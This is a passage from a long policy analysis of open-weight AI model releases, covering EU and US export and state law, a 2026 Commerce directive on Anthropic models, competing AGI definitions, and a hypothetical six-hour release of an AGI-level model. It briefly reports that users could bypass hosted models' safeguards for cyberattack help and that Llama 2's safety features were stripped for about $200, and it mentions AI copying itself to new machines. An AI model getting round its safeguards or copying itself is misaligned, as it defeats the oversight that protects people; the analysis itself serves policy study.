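The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that BIS rescinded it, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the United States in practice has no general licensing requirement aimed at exports of model weights.

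### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's hosted models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models by a different route, sending Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could have access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered foreign people in every country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown, researchers had reportedly found that users could bypass the models' safeguards and get unrestricted help with cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

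On June 26 the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls altogether on June 30, as reported in Egypt Independent's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (2026).

Neither model was open-weight, and Anthropic offered only hosted access to them. The letter treated such access as an export, which was its legal weakness. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have that power yet. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23 to overturn the directive.

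The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive because giving a foreign national in the United States the compiled version of a program doesn't count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

The same essay suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on the exclusion for published software. That defence looks weaker because Anthropic's customers could get answers from the models but couldn't obtain the weights or pass them on, so the models weren't available to the public in the way the regulation describes. The exclusion would have been a much better defence for a developer that had posted its weights.

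The directive also shows that the current rules depend little on how much control a developer keeps. The government's authority over hosted access is doubtful, although the provider can cut off that access in minutes. Its authority over a private transfer of weights is stronger because, according to the essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology. But a public download, which nobody can reverse, falls outside the export rules.

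### Export controls after the weights are public

The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as free of borders, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. A letter to Anthropic could not restrict access to a model that anybody could download from a Chinese developer.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right "chokepoints". Kimi K3's hardware requirements suggest where those might be. A government can't stop people from copying the 1.56-terabyte file, but it can restrict sales of the accelerators that run it or pressure the few companies that host it for others.

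Officials were considering measures of this kind in September 2026. Lawfare described reports that the administration might restrict what American companies could supply to Moonshot by putting it on the Entity List, and might make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. More than 230 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

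Such measures would not change whether K3 is available. A liability rule for hosts would make K3 much harder for ordinary Americans to use, since most can't run it themselves. It would do little against a criminal group that already has the file and eight accelerators, or against a host in another country. Chip controls could slow a criminal group only if it doesn't already own or rent enough chips.

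### Whether the United States could control a first publication

The government's remaining opportunity to restrict a downloadable model comes before the developer publishes it. Section 734.7 excludes items that are already public, but unreleased weights are subject to the export regulations if they count as technology. The Commerce Department could therefore try sending the developer a letter like Anthropic's before the upload, on the theory that posting the file worldwide exports it to every country.

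The developer would have a good answer, because the regulation lists posting on a public website as a way to remove an item from control and has no stated requirement for permission. But it's unclear from the text whether an upload that violated such a letter would count. The government would have a stronger case if it changed the regulation first, as it did for gun files in 2020. Those files are reasonably comparable to model weights, because both work as soon as someone loads them into the right machine. Mayer Brown mentions that BIS could also use a temporary control category for models above some technical threshold.

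Any such rule would face a free-speech challenge. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from publishing without official permission. The cases on computer code are less consistent than *The Open Weight Paradox* claims. It says that courts have consistently treated code as protected expression, so a ban on publishing it must pass the strictest test. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for decrypting DVDs. It applied a less demanding test because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

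Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. Programmers write and read source code to communicate with each other, while nobody writes weights by hand and people can learn very little by reading them. A developer could reply that researchers publish weights so others can study and test them, a normal part of scientific exchange. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

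That advice is sensible, partly because the Supreme Court has already described such protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, it required the censor to decide quickly and to justify any ban before a judge. A law that covered only a few extremely capable models, set clear criteria and followed that procedure would have a much better chance of surviving in court than a secret letter. Requiring a licence for every downloadable model would probably fail if courts treated weights as speech at all.

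### "Deploy" in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as letting any outside party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. A public download fits this definition because people who have the weights can do all of these things. Hosted access also fits because customers can use the model.

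A developer deploys a model if it shares the model with even one third party, whatever the licence, unless the main purpose is to let others develop or evaluate it. Giving weights to a few safety testers is therefore exempt, but posting them publicly presumably is not, even if the developer hopes that some downloaders will test the model.

SB 53 doesn't ban any release. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, covering the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and publish and follow a safety framework. Catastrophic risk includes the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Brookings'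 *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law's approach as structured transparency that builds evidence for later regulation.

Some provisions apply differently to open weights without naming them. Developers must explain in their safety framework how they secure "unreleased model weights", so this requirement ends at publication, much as the European one does. Information from a model also doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if the public can already find it in a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger by showing that an existing open-weight model gives the same instructions.

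Fine-tuners are even less likely to have duties than in Europe. The compute used in the original training counts towards a modified model's total, but the law applies only to developers who themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. Someone who downloads a frontier model and uses little compute to remove its safeguards is therefore not a frontier developer.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar definition of deployment. It covered making a frontier model foreseeably available to one or more third parties for use, modification or copying, which includes a public download. That version would also have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have prevented the developer from publishing an open-weight model at all. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December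 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of it with provisions modelled on California's. A public download should therefore be treated much the same in both states, as a deployment that requires disclosure.

### The June 2026 executive order and bills in Congress

Ten days before the directive to Anthropic, President Trump issued an executive order that created what Mayer Brown calls a mechanism for voluntary collaboration on releasing frontier models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Because the tests would happen before release, a developer could take part as easily whether it planned a public download or hosted access.

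Hosted and open-weight models would differ after the tests, when they are released. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, it first limited access to about 20 organisations approved by the White House, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. A company that hosts its model can start this way and add customers later. The developer of an open-weight model could also begin with a short list of recipients, but releasing it to the public would be a single irreversible step. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but argues that they should face the same requirements to reduce risk as closed ones.

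Bills in Congress vary more than the state laws. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most powerful systems to join a federal testing programme before deployment. Its definition of deployment is clearer than California's because it expressly includes releasing an open-source system.

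Another Hawley bill would ban importing AI models from China and exporting AI models to China, including open-source ones, according to Just Security, a legal website. For American developers, this could amount to a ban on public download, because a public page can't reliably exclude people in China, and a single downloader there could pass the file to everyone else in the country. The import ban would affect Americans who download Qwen or Kimi K3, although it would be hard to enforce against individuals using torrents.

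The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote use of items already subject to the export regulations. Published weights are not subject to those regulations, so the bill, as Mayer Brown describes it, would give the government more control over hosted models without affecting downloadable ones.

The table sets out each rule as it would apply to a public download.

| Rule | What triggers it | Does the number of recipients matter? | Does the licence matter? | What the classification changes |
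|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: placing on the market | First supply in the EU, including a first upload for public download | No | No | The developer takes on a provider's duties |
| AI Act: open-source exemption | Public weights and documentation, a qualifying licence and no monetisation | No | Yes | Removes the documentation duties and the need for an EU representative |
| AI Act: systemic risk | Leading capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Only as a factor in designation by the Commission | No | Ends the exemption and adds duties to assess and reduce risk |
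| US export rules: "published" | Public availability with no restriction on further sharing | No | Yes, if it restricts sharing | The weights fall outside the export rules |
| January 2025 rule (abandoned) | Export of powerful closed weights | No, one foreign recipient was enough | Only through the test for "published" | Required a licence, but exempted published weights |
| June 2026 directive (lifted) | Access to two Anthropic models by any foreign person | No, one was enough | No | Required a licence; didn't concern downloadable models |
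| California's SB 53 | Making a frontier model available to a third party | No | No | Requires a transparency report and, from large developers, risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | Making a frontier model foreseeably available to a third party | No | No | Would have banned releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| June 2026 executive order | A developer's voluntary participation before release | No | No | Gives the government early access to the model |
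| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Deployment, expressly including open-source release | No | No | Would require federal testing first |
| Hawley's China bill | Import of models from China or export to it | No | No | Would ban the transfer, even of open-source models |
| Remote Access Security Act (bill) | Remote access to items under export control | No | Only through the test for "published" | Would let BIS regulate hosted access; wouldn't reach published weights |

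## What "AGI-level" means and whether the weights are the whole system

European and Californian law both use training computation as a proxy for what a model can do. People who ask about an "AGI-level" release care about the abilities themselves, and they disagree about which abilities count. The download would be a file of weights, and a working agent needs several other things, though people tend to talk as if the download itself could be an AGI.

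### Five thresholds and how to test them

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter contains no test. A tester would have to list the economy's tasks, give each one a value, and check whether

value of the tasks at which the system beats people ÷ value of all tasks > ½

Each part of the charter's definition is open to argument. Counting physical work makes the threshold much harder for a model without a body to reach. A task's market price also falls once a machine does it cheaply, so a system could lower its own score by succeeding. Fortune (2025) describes another definition OpenAI has used in public, which covers only cognitive tasks and requires the system to do them at least as well as a human. A model that equals people at most office work would meet that definition but not the charter's.

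In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and co-authors at Google DeepMind proposed a series of AGI levels instead of a single threshold. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises them, a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Systems from around 2024 reached only the level below these, "Emerging", which is roughly the ability of an unskilled person. One of the proposal's six principles, listed by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is to judge a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it. By that principle, weights that nobody has downloaded yet could already be an AGI. The argument about public downloads also depends on what people could do.

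The levels came without a set of tests. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Testers then calculate the percentage of people the system beats in each of ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition. The paper's example profiles are hypothetical, so there are no scores for real systems yet. The comparison group has also changed. The median adult with a secondary education knows much less law than the median lawyer, so a model could beat that adult in every faculty and still not be "Competent" by the 2023 standard.

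*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. Each ability counts for 10%, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got 0% for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it.

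Those scores date from October 2025, so they don't cover 2026 models. Some of the most impressive progress since then couldn't have raised them, because GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI-run proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time, but a model that can produce such a proof gets the same 10% as one that is good at calculus.

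Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower threshold, "minimal AGI", which an artificial agent meets if it can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. A system that beat the median person in all ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues identify would probably be close to minimal AGI.

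Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, reserves the term AGI for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which researchers train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Passing would be strong evidence of originality, but nobody could run the test on a downloaded model, because any current model's training data already includes relativity. The test evaluates a way of building models, and a failure might only mean that too little text survives from before 1911.

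### Forecasts from autumn 2026

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* covers an interview in which Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that on November 25, 2026, he gave minimal AGI a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A month earlier, Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reported that Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029.

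The two forecasts sound similar but are hard to reconcile, because Hassabis's AGI resembles Legg's *full* AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027 and Legg's earlier estimate of the gap between minimal and full AGI still held, full AGI would arrive between about 2030 and 2033, later than Hassabis forecasts.

Neither forecast is easy to dismiss. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters, AI researchers and Todd had all expected too little, and company leaders had expected only slightly too much. But people who forecast eighteen months of progress well may still be wrong about AGI, especially when they mean different things by it.

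### How "an AGI was released" could be both true and false

Suppose a developer posts a new model for public download. With ordinary office software and a file for its notes, it outperforms people at 60% of the economy's work by value. Within a single session, it can do anything a well-educated adult can do. But the model retains nothing when the session ends, and in the next one it can only reread its notes. It has never produced a theory on the scale of relativity.

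| Standard | Is this model an AGI? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, if it works with enough autonomy |
| Levels of Morris and co-authors | Yes, at least "Competent", if it beats the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks and learning within a session is enough |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, it scores 90% |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Arguable, since most people can learn a job over several months |
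| Hassabis's full range | No |

A released model could count as an AGI under the charter but not under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, even if everyone agreed about what it could do. The reverse is also possible, because Hendrycks and colleagues test what well-educated people commonly know and leave out specialised, economically valuable know-how. A model could therefore score 100% on their test and still be worse than surgeons, tax lawyers and electricians at their jobs.

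*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a report by the consultancy Forrester, describes a first stage of AGI that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. This stage falls short of the charter, which requires high autonomy, and of the standard set by Morris and co-authors, who also use the word "competent" but apply it to performance across most tasks.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that policy should ignore the AGI threshold and track specific dangerous abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. This is good advice for deciding what to release, because a system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI if it can't fold clothes.

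### The OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more precise definition because their contracts tied Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI. Their 2019 contract used almost the same words as the charter, according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report that a 2023 agreement added a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

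A profit test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but a model could fail it simply because its weights were public, which is an odd result. If OpenAI published the weights, other companies could sell access to the same model and drive down the price, so OpenAI might never earn $100 billion from it.

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025. Before that, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, Fortune reported. OpenAI (2025) announced that under the new terms, an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want a strict panel. Two months before the agreement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term",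 according to The Decoder.

OpenAI said the same agreement now allowed it to release open-weight models that "meet requisite capability criteria". People sometimes describe this as permission to publish weights below a capability limit. That is the natural reading, because Microsoft's exclusive rights would lose much of their value if anyone could download OpenAI's best model. But OpenAI didn't say whether the criteria set a maximum, what they measured or who applied them. Nor did it say that the expert panel had any part in approving open-weight releases.

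In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. On April 27 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, under which its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence would be non-exclusive. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The announcement mentioned neither the panel nor open weights, so it is unclear whether the capability criteria still apply. With a non-exclusive licence, Microsoft presumably has less reason to insist on them.

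### What an agent needs besides the weights

A language model by itself turns text into more text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a surrounding program, usually called a harness or scaffold. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. The model replies with a request, for instance to open a file. The program opens the file, adds its contents to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the task is done or the program stops it.

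| Component | What it adds | Does a download of the weights include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Runs the model's calculations | Not in the weights file, though developers often publish it too |
| Harness and tools | Let the model act and check the results | Only if the developer publishes them, but others can write their own |
| Stored memory | Notes and records from earlier work | No |
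| Computing power | Determines the speed, the number of copies and the length of reasoning | No |
| Accounts and private data | Give access to email, databases or laboratory machines | No |
| A way to keep learning | Turns experience into lasting knowledge or skill | Only if the developer publishes it and the user can afford to run it |

Companies already treat some of these as separate property. In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI listed model weights, inference code, fine-tuning code and data-centre technology separately.

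Todd attributes recent progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at the time of use, and agent scaffolding. The first two are forms of training, so their results are in the weights. Someone who downloads a model has to supply the other two, and those two can greatly affect where the model falls on the scale. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives OpenAI's o3 as a possible "partial AGI", but only in a "tooled and scaffolded" form and mainly for mathematics, programming and some hard sciences.

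Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz measures its searching rather than its memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues try to prevent tools or tricks from compensating for a missing ability, so they might not credit the model in the earlier example for its notes. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that their definition also doesn't specify whether the system only has to answer prompts well or must act on its own. Weights with only a chat window could meet the first requirement, but the system needs a harness to meet the second.

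If a hosted service passes a test for AGI, the result applies to the service as a whole. If the developer later posts the weights, the downloaded model might not pass. To find out, someone would have to test the published files with a harness and hardware that the public can get.

### When the download is the AGI-level system

The simplest case is a model that passes with a short, generic harness on rented machines. Its abilities are almost entirely in the weights, so anyone who can run them has the AGI-level system for practical purposes. A competent programmer could add the missing parts in a few days.

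If the model needs an elaborate private harness, the download at first provides only part of the system. Outsiders will probably build a replacement, since they can write and compare harnesses without the developer's help, and a model near AGI level should be good enough at programming that it could do much of the work. Replacing the weights is much harder because it requires training a comparable model. A developer that publishes the weights but keeps the harness private has therefore given away the part that took the most computing power to make. The system might also rely on a second, unreleased model, and the public would then have to find a substitute for it.

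Differences in computing power create a subtler gap. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 2% of its attempts, and software can recognise a correct answer. By the same formula as for leaks, a hundred independent attempts have about an 87% chance of producing at least one success. A company that can afford a hundred attempts therefore has a much more capable system than a hobbyist who can afford one, even though both use the same weights. A developer might demonstrate AGI-level work with a computing budget that few downloaders could match.

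Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Someone running an old model file wouldn't get all of that saving, because part of it comes from newer models that need less computation for the same result. If only the hardware improved, at the 1.5-fold yearly rate they cite, the job would still cost about $88 million. They also warn that more advanced AI may need far more computing power. For years, most people might be unable to afford to run the file, though a government could.

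Continued learning makes the biggest difference. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from the text they are given, and argue that a truly adaptive system should also retain new knowledge and skills over time. If a hosted system does this by updating its weights every week, and its developer publishes the weights in January, the public's copy will be five months old by June.

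If the snapshot comes with the means to keep learning, downloaded copies may develop into rather different systems. If the learning process stays on the developer's computers, the public gets a model that can no longer retain anything new. By Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, that model isn't an AGI, even though the hosted system it came from may be. If the system instead learns by adding notes to a private store, without changing its weights, a downloaded copy with the same software would start with an empty store but could learn as well as the original.

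An old snapshot can still be AGI-level, because most of the definitions compare a system with people, not with the newest AI. If the January weights could, without further updates, do everything a well-educated adult can do, they will still be able to do so in June. The snapshot may nevertheless be a poor choice for a company whose competitors use the newer version, or for defending a network against that version.

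## How a downloadable AGI-level system would be classified

Suppose an American company finishes a model about the size of Kimi K3. Testers run it with a short, publicly available harness and find that it can do everything a well-educated adult can do, so it meets the AGI threshold of Hendrycks and colleagues. The company posts the weights on a public page under the MIT licence, along with the architecture, the inference code and instructions for use. It doesn't publish the training code or the training data, or describe the data. Six hours later, it takes the page down. Forty people have complete copies, and each needs a cluster of about sixteen accelerators to run the model.

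Downloading all 1.56 terabytes in the six hours before the page came down required a connection of about 580 megabits a second. A home connection of 100 megabits a second would have downloaded only about 17% of the file in that time, so the forty probably had fast fibre, a university network or a rented server.

### The six-hour release under four tests

The model was widely available between noon and six because anyone could find the page and download a complete copy without approval. Most households couldn't have finished the download at home, but anyone could have rented a server to do it. Running the model requires a cluster, which limits who can use it but doesn't affect who can get it. At seven o'clock a newcomer depends on the forty for a copy, but the company can no longer keep the model from the public on its own.

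The length of the download window matters if it is very short. If the company had taken the page down after ten minutes, even a server with a 10-gigabit connection would have downloaded less than half the file. The public would never have had access to the model, so the test has to require that people could get a complete copy.

The model isn't open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition because, although the licence is suitable, the company withheld the training code and any description of the data. Under the G7's labels, it is "Open Weights AI".

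The company doesn't get the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act either. It has met the conditions on licensing and publication, but the exemption excludes models with systemic risk, and a model at this level would almost certainly count as one because it would match the most advanced models. If human-level models become ordinary, a new one may no longer be among the most advanced, and only the Act's presumption of systemic risk based on training computation would still exclude it.

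American export rules don't cover the weights once the company has posted them, because the public can get them and the MIT licence lets anyone pass them on. The government might instead try the Treasury Department's sanctions powers, but Harvard Law Review notes that the law behind those powers bars controls on "informational materials", a limit known as the Berman Amendment. Whether weights are informational materials is unsettled, though a plaintiff challenging the Anthropic directive has argued that Anthropic's models are.

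### Changing one fact at a time

Each row of the table below changes one fact about the release, along with whatever necessarily follows from it.

| Case | Widely available? | Open source by the Initiative's definition? | EU open-source exemption? | Outside US export rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour public download | Yes | No, training code and data information are missing | No, systemic risk | Yes, published |
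| 10,000 approved institutions under contract | No, others need approval | No, the contract forbids sharing | No, the contract forbids sharing, and systemic risk | No |
| A thief posts the weights as a torrent | Yes | No, the owner has granted no freedoms | No, there is no licence | Unclear |
| Hosted service with a billion users | No | No | No, the weights aren't public | The weights, no; customers' access, probably |
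| Full release with code and data | Yes | Yes | No, systemic risk | Yes, published |
| Weights posted, agent software withheld | The weights, yes; the software, no | No | No, systemic risk | The weights, yes; the software, no |
| Six-hour download of a weak model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, published |

For the 10,000 institutions, the answer in every column is no. Being subject to the export rules doesn't mean the company needs a licence for each foreign institution. According to Tech Policy Press, BIS doesn't currently enforce 4E091, the control category for model weights. The Commerce Department could still impose a requirement by letter, as it did with Anthropic.

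Theft is the clearest case in which a model can become available without permission. MIRI (2024) describes a leak as weights becoming widely available without the developer's consent, and NTIA's consultation likewise referred to weights that had become widely available "either inadvertently or purposely". The public can download weights from a torrent, whoever started it. But if an intelligence agency steals the weights and keeps them to itself, the public still can't get the model.

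Export law is harder to apply to a stolen model. The definition of "published" doesn't specify who must have made the weights available. A thief's torrent comes with no restrictions on further sharing, so a literal reading would exempt the weights from export controls. A court might well refuse to let a crime remove those controls.

The hosted service is the least open case in the table because none of its billion users can copy the model, even though it has 25 million users for every person who downloaded the original model. The government could also try to cut off their access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order to Anthropic unprecedented.

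The export rules treat unused access differently for publication and for private release. A public page counts as publication even if few people visit it. For a private release, BIS has said that "theoretical or potential access" isn't enough, as Harvard Law Review explains. So the company can free its weights from control by letting everyone download them, but if it keeps them private, it hasn't exported them merely because a foreign engineer could have opened the file.

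Publishing the training code and data would change only whether the system meets the Open Source Initiative's definition, and wouldn't restore the EU exemption. It would matter a great deal to researchers looking for planted flaws in the data, but would hardly affect anyone who only wanted to run the model.

Withholding the agent software matters little in the original example, because the model passed with a harness that anyone can get. If it passed only with the company's private software, the weights would still be widely available, but an AGI-level system would not be until somebody wrote a good enough replacement. A news report that said only that the weights were available would be accurate, but it would mislead readers about whether they could get the whole system.

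### Whether dangerous capability should change the label

In the table's last row, a weak model gets a different answer only in the EU exemption column. Some people want capability to count for more, so that a model stops being called "open" once it is dangerous enough. Others think "open" describes access and should mean the same thing for a spell checker and an AGI.

The best reason to keep the meaning of "open" fixed is that people need the word most when a model is dangerous. If a hospital's security team read that a powerful new model was "not open", they would reasonably conclude that criminals couldn't download it. If downloadable models were no longer called open once they became dangerously capable, the team would be wrong about the models where that mistake does the most harm.

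A capability condition would also make the label unstable. MIRI told NTIA that new prompting methods, scaffolding and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that nobody predicted before release. A model could therefore stop being open months after release because someone wrote better scaffolding for it, even though people still had their copies. People who disagreed about whether a model was an AGI would also have to disagree about whether it was open, even if they agreed that anyone could download it.

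The case for letting the "open" label lapse starts with its practical effects. An open licence removes paperwork in Europe, and publishing a model's weights removes them from American export control. In August 2026, American open models gained another privilege. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that, under the framework for the voluntary tests created by the June executive order, only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would have to submit them before release. American companies' open-weight models would be exempt.

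Under that framework, the company in the example could avoid government testing by posting its weights publicly. If it kept the model on its own computers, where the model could still be repaired or withdrawn, the company would be expected to take part. This seems backwards, since testing before release is most useful when nobody can undo the release. The tests are voluntary, but industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping them would be risky, so a company would still benefit from the exemption.

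The exemption can reasonably be defended for open-weight models that trail the best closed ones, but this defence does not cover the model in the example, which is at the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that gap holds, the government will usually have tested a closed model with similar abilities before an open-weight one appears, so a second test would add little.

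It may also be hard to tell which models are exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the exemption would cover weights posted for six hours, a gated download, or a promise to post the weights next month.

These are good reasons to deny dangerous models the privilege, but weak reasons to redefine "open". Lawmakers can withhold the privilege without changing the definition. Under the EU's AI Act, a model with systemic risk can still have a free and open-source licence, but it doesn't get the exemption. The American framework could do the same by testing every model above a stated level of hacking ability, however the developer plans to release it.

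Defining "open" to exclude dangerous models could help a careless developer avoid obligations that come with the label. If a law required companies to publish a risk assessment before releasing an "open" model, a company that released a dangerous one could argue that the requirement didn't apply.

The temptation to redefine "open source" is understandable in one situation, where an official has to apply an old rule that uses the term. Suppose a city's purchasing rule, written years ago, lets departments install "open-source AI" without a security review. An official who has to apply it on the day of the AGI-level release can't amend it in time, and might prefer to decide that such a model isn't open source. In this example that decision would be correct, but only because the code and data are missing. If the developer had released everything, the honest course would be to say that the model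 is open source and that the rule needs changing.

### What may be different at AGI level

The number of recipients is a poor measure of whether a model is open. For an AGI-level system, it may also be a poor measure of the model's effects, because one early copy could matter more than millions of later ones.

According to Astral Codex Ten, if closed models are aligned with human interests and open-weight ones are dangerous, the closed AIs will have six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and plan a response. Nobody gets that time if the frontier model is itself downloadable. A group could start running it as soon as it was released and spend months looking for unrepaired software flaws. If an equally capable model were released a year later, ten million people might download it, but defenders would already have had a year to use similar models, and many of the flaws would be fixed.

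How much one copy matters depends on how far ahead the model is and who the forty holders are, neither of which can be known from the count alone. If several companies have better unreleased models, they can help defenders at once, and the early copy loses much of its value. A hobbyist with one rented cluster can run a limited number of copies, while a government with a large data centre could run thousands. If all forty are hobbyists, the main danger is that they pass the file to someone with more computers.

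Aguirre (2025) argues in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* that a leak and a deliberate release may also have similar effects, because in either case many people would soon have an AGI without guardrails. Once the weights are out "by design or by breach", people will copy them, because the file is easy to copy and the model is useful, and will train away the safeguards. Aguirre gives the example of Llama 2, whose safety features somebody removed for about $200 in server fees.

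Aguirre's argument is convincing for a leak that reaches the public and for any AI built roughly like today's. It's less convincing when the thief has reasons to keep the model secret. A spy agency that steals an AGI loses most of its advantage if it shares the file, so the theft may give the model to only one rival.

A leak differs from a planned release even when the stolen model reaches the public. The company in the example could test its model first, warn network operators and publish instructions and a hash. Law-abiding businesses could then use the model. After a leak, criminals have the model, but cautious companies may avoid it because they have no licence. The leak could therefore be worse for defenders, even though the same number of people hold a copy. A developer can also cancel a planned release after a bad test result, whereas a thief releases the model without waiting for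 test results.

None of this is a reason to classify a leaked model differently from a released one for availability, since strangers can get the model either way. MIRI makes the related point that controls on hosted versions do little to reduce risk once people can get the weights elsewhere. The developer's consent matters for permission and for deciding whom to blame.

The idea of a recipient would be hard to apply to a system that could copy itself to new machines, since a new copy could exist without any person having obtained it.

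### How loose wording spoils a forecast

Forecasters have asked how much time will pass between the first AI that could automate 65% of current labour and an equally capable model available as a "free, open-source program". The answer would be useful because it is roughly how long society would have to prepare, but the question as worded could have several correct answers.

Suppose a company creates the first such AI and offers it only as a hosted service. The following events happen over the next two and a half years:

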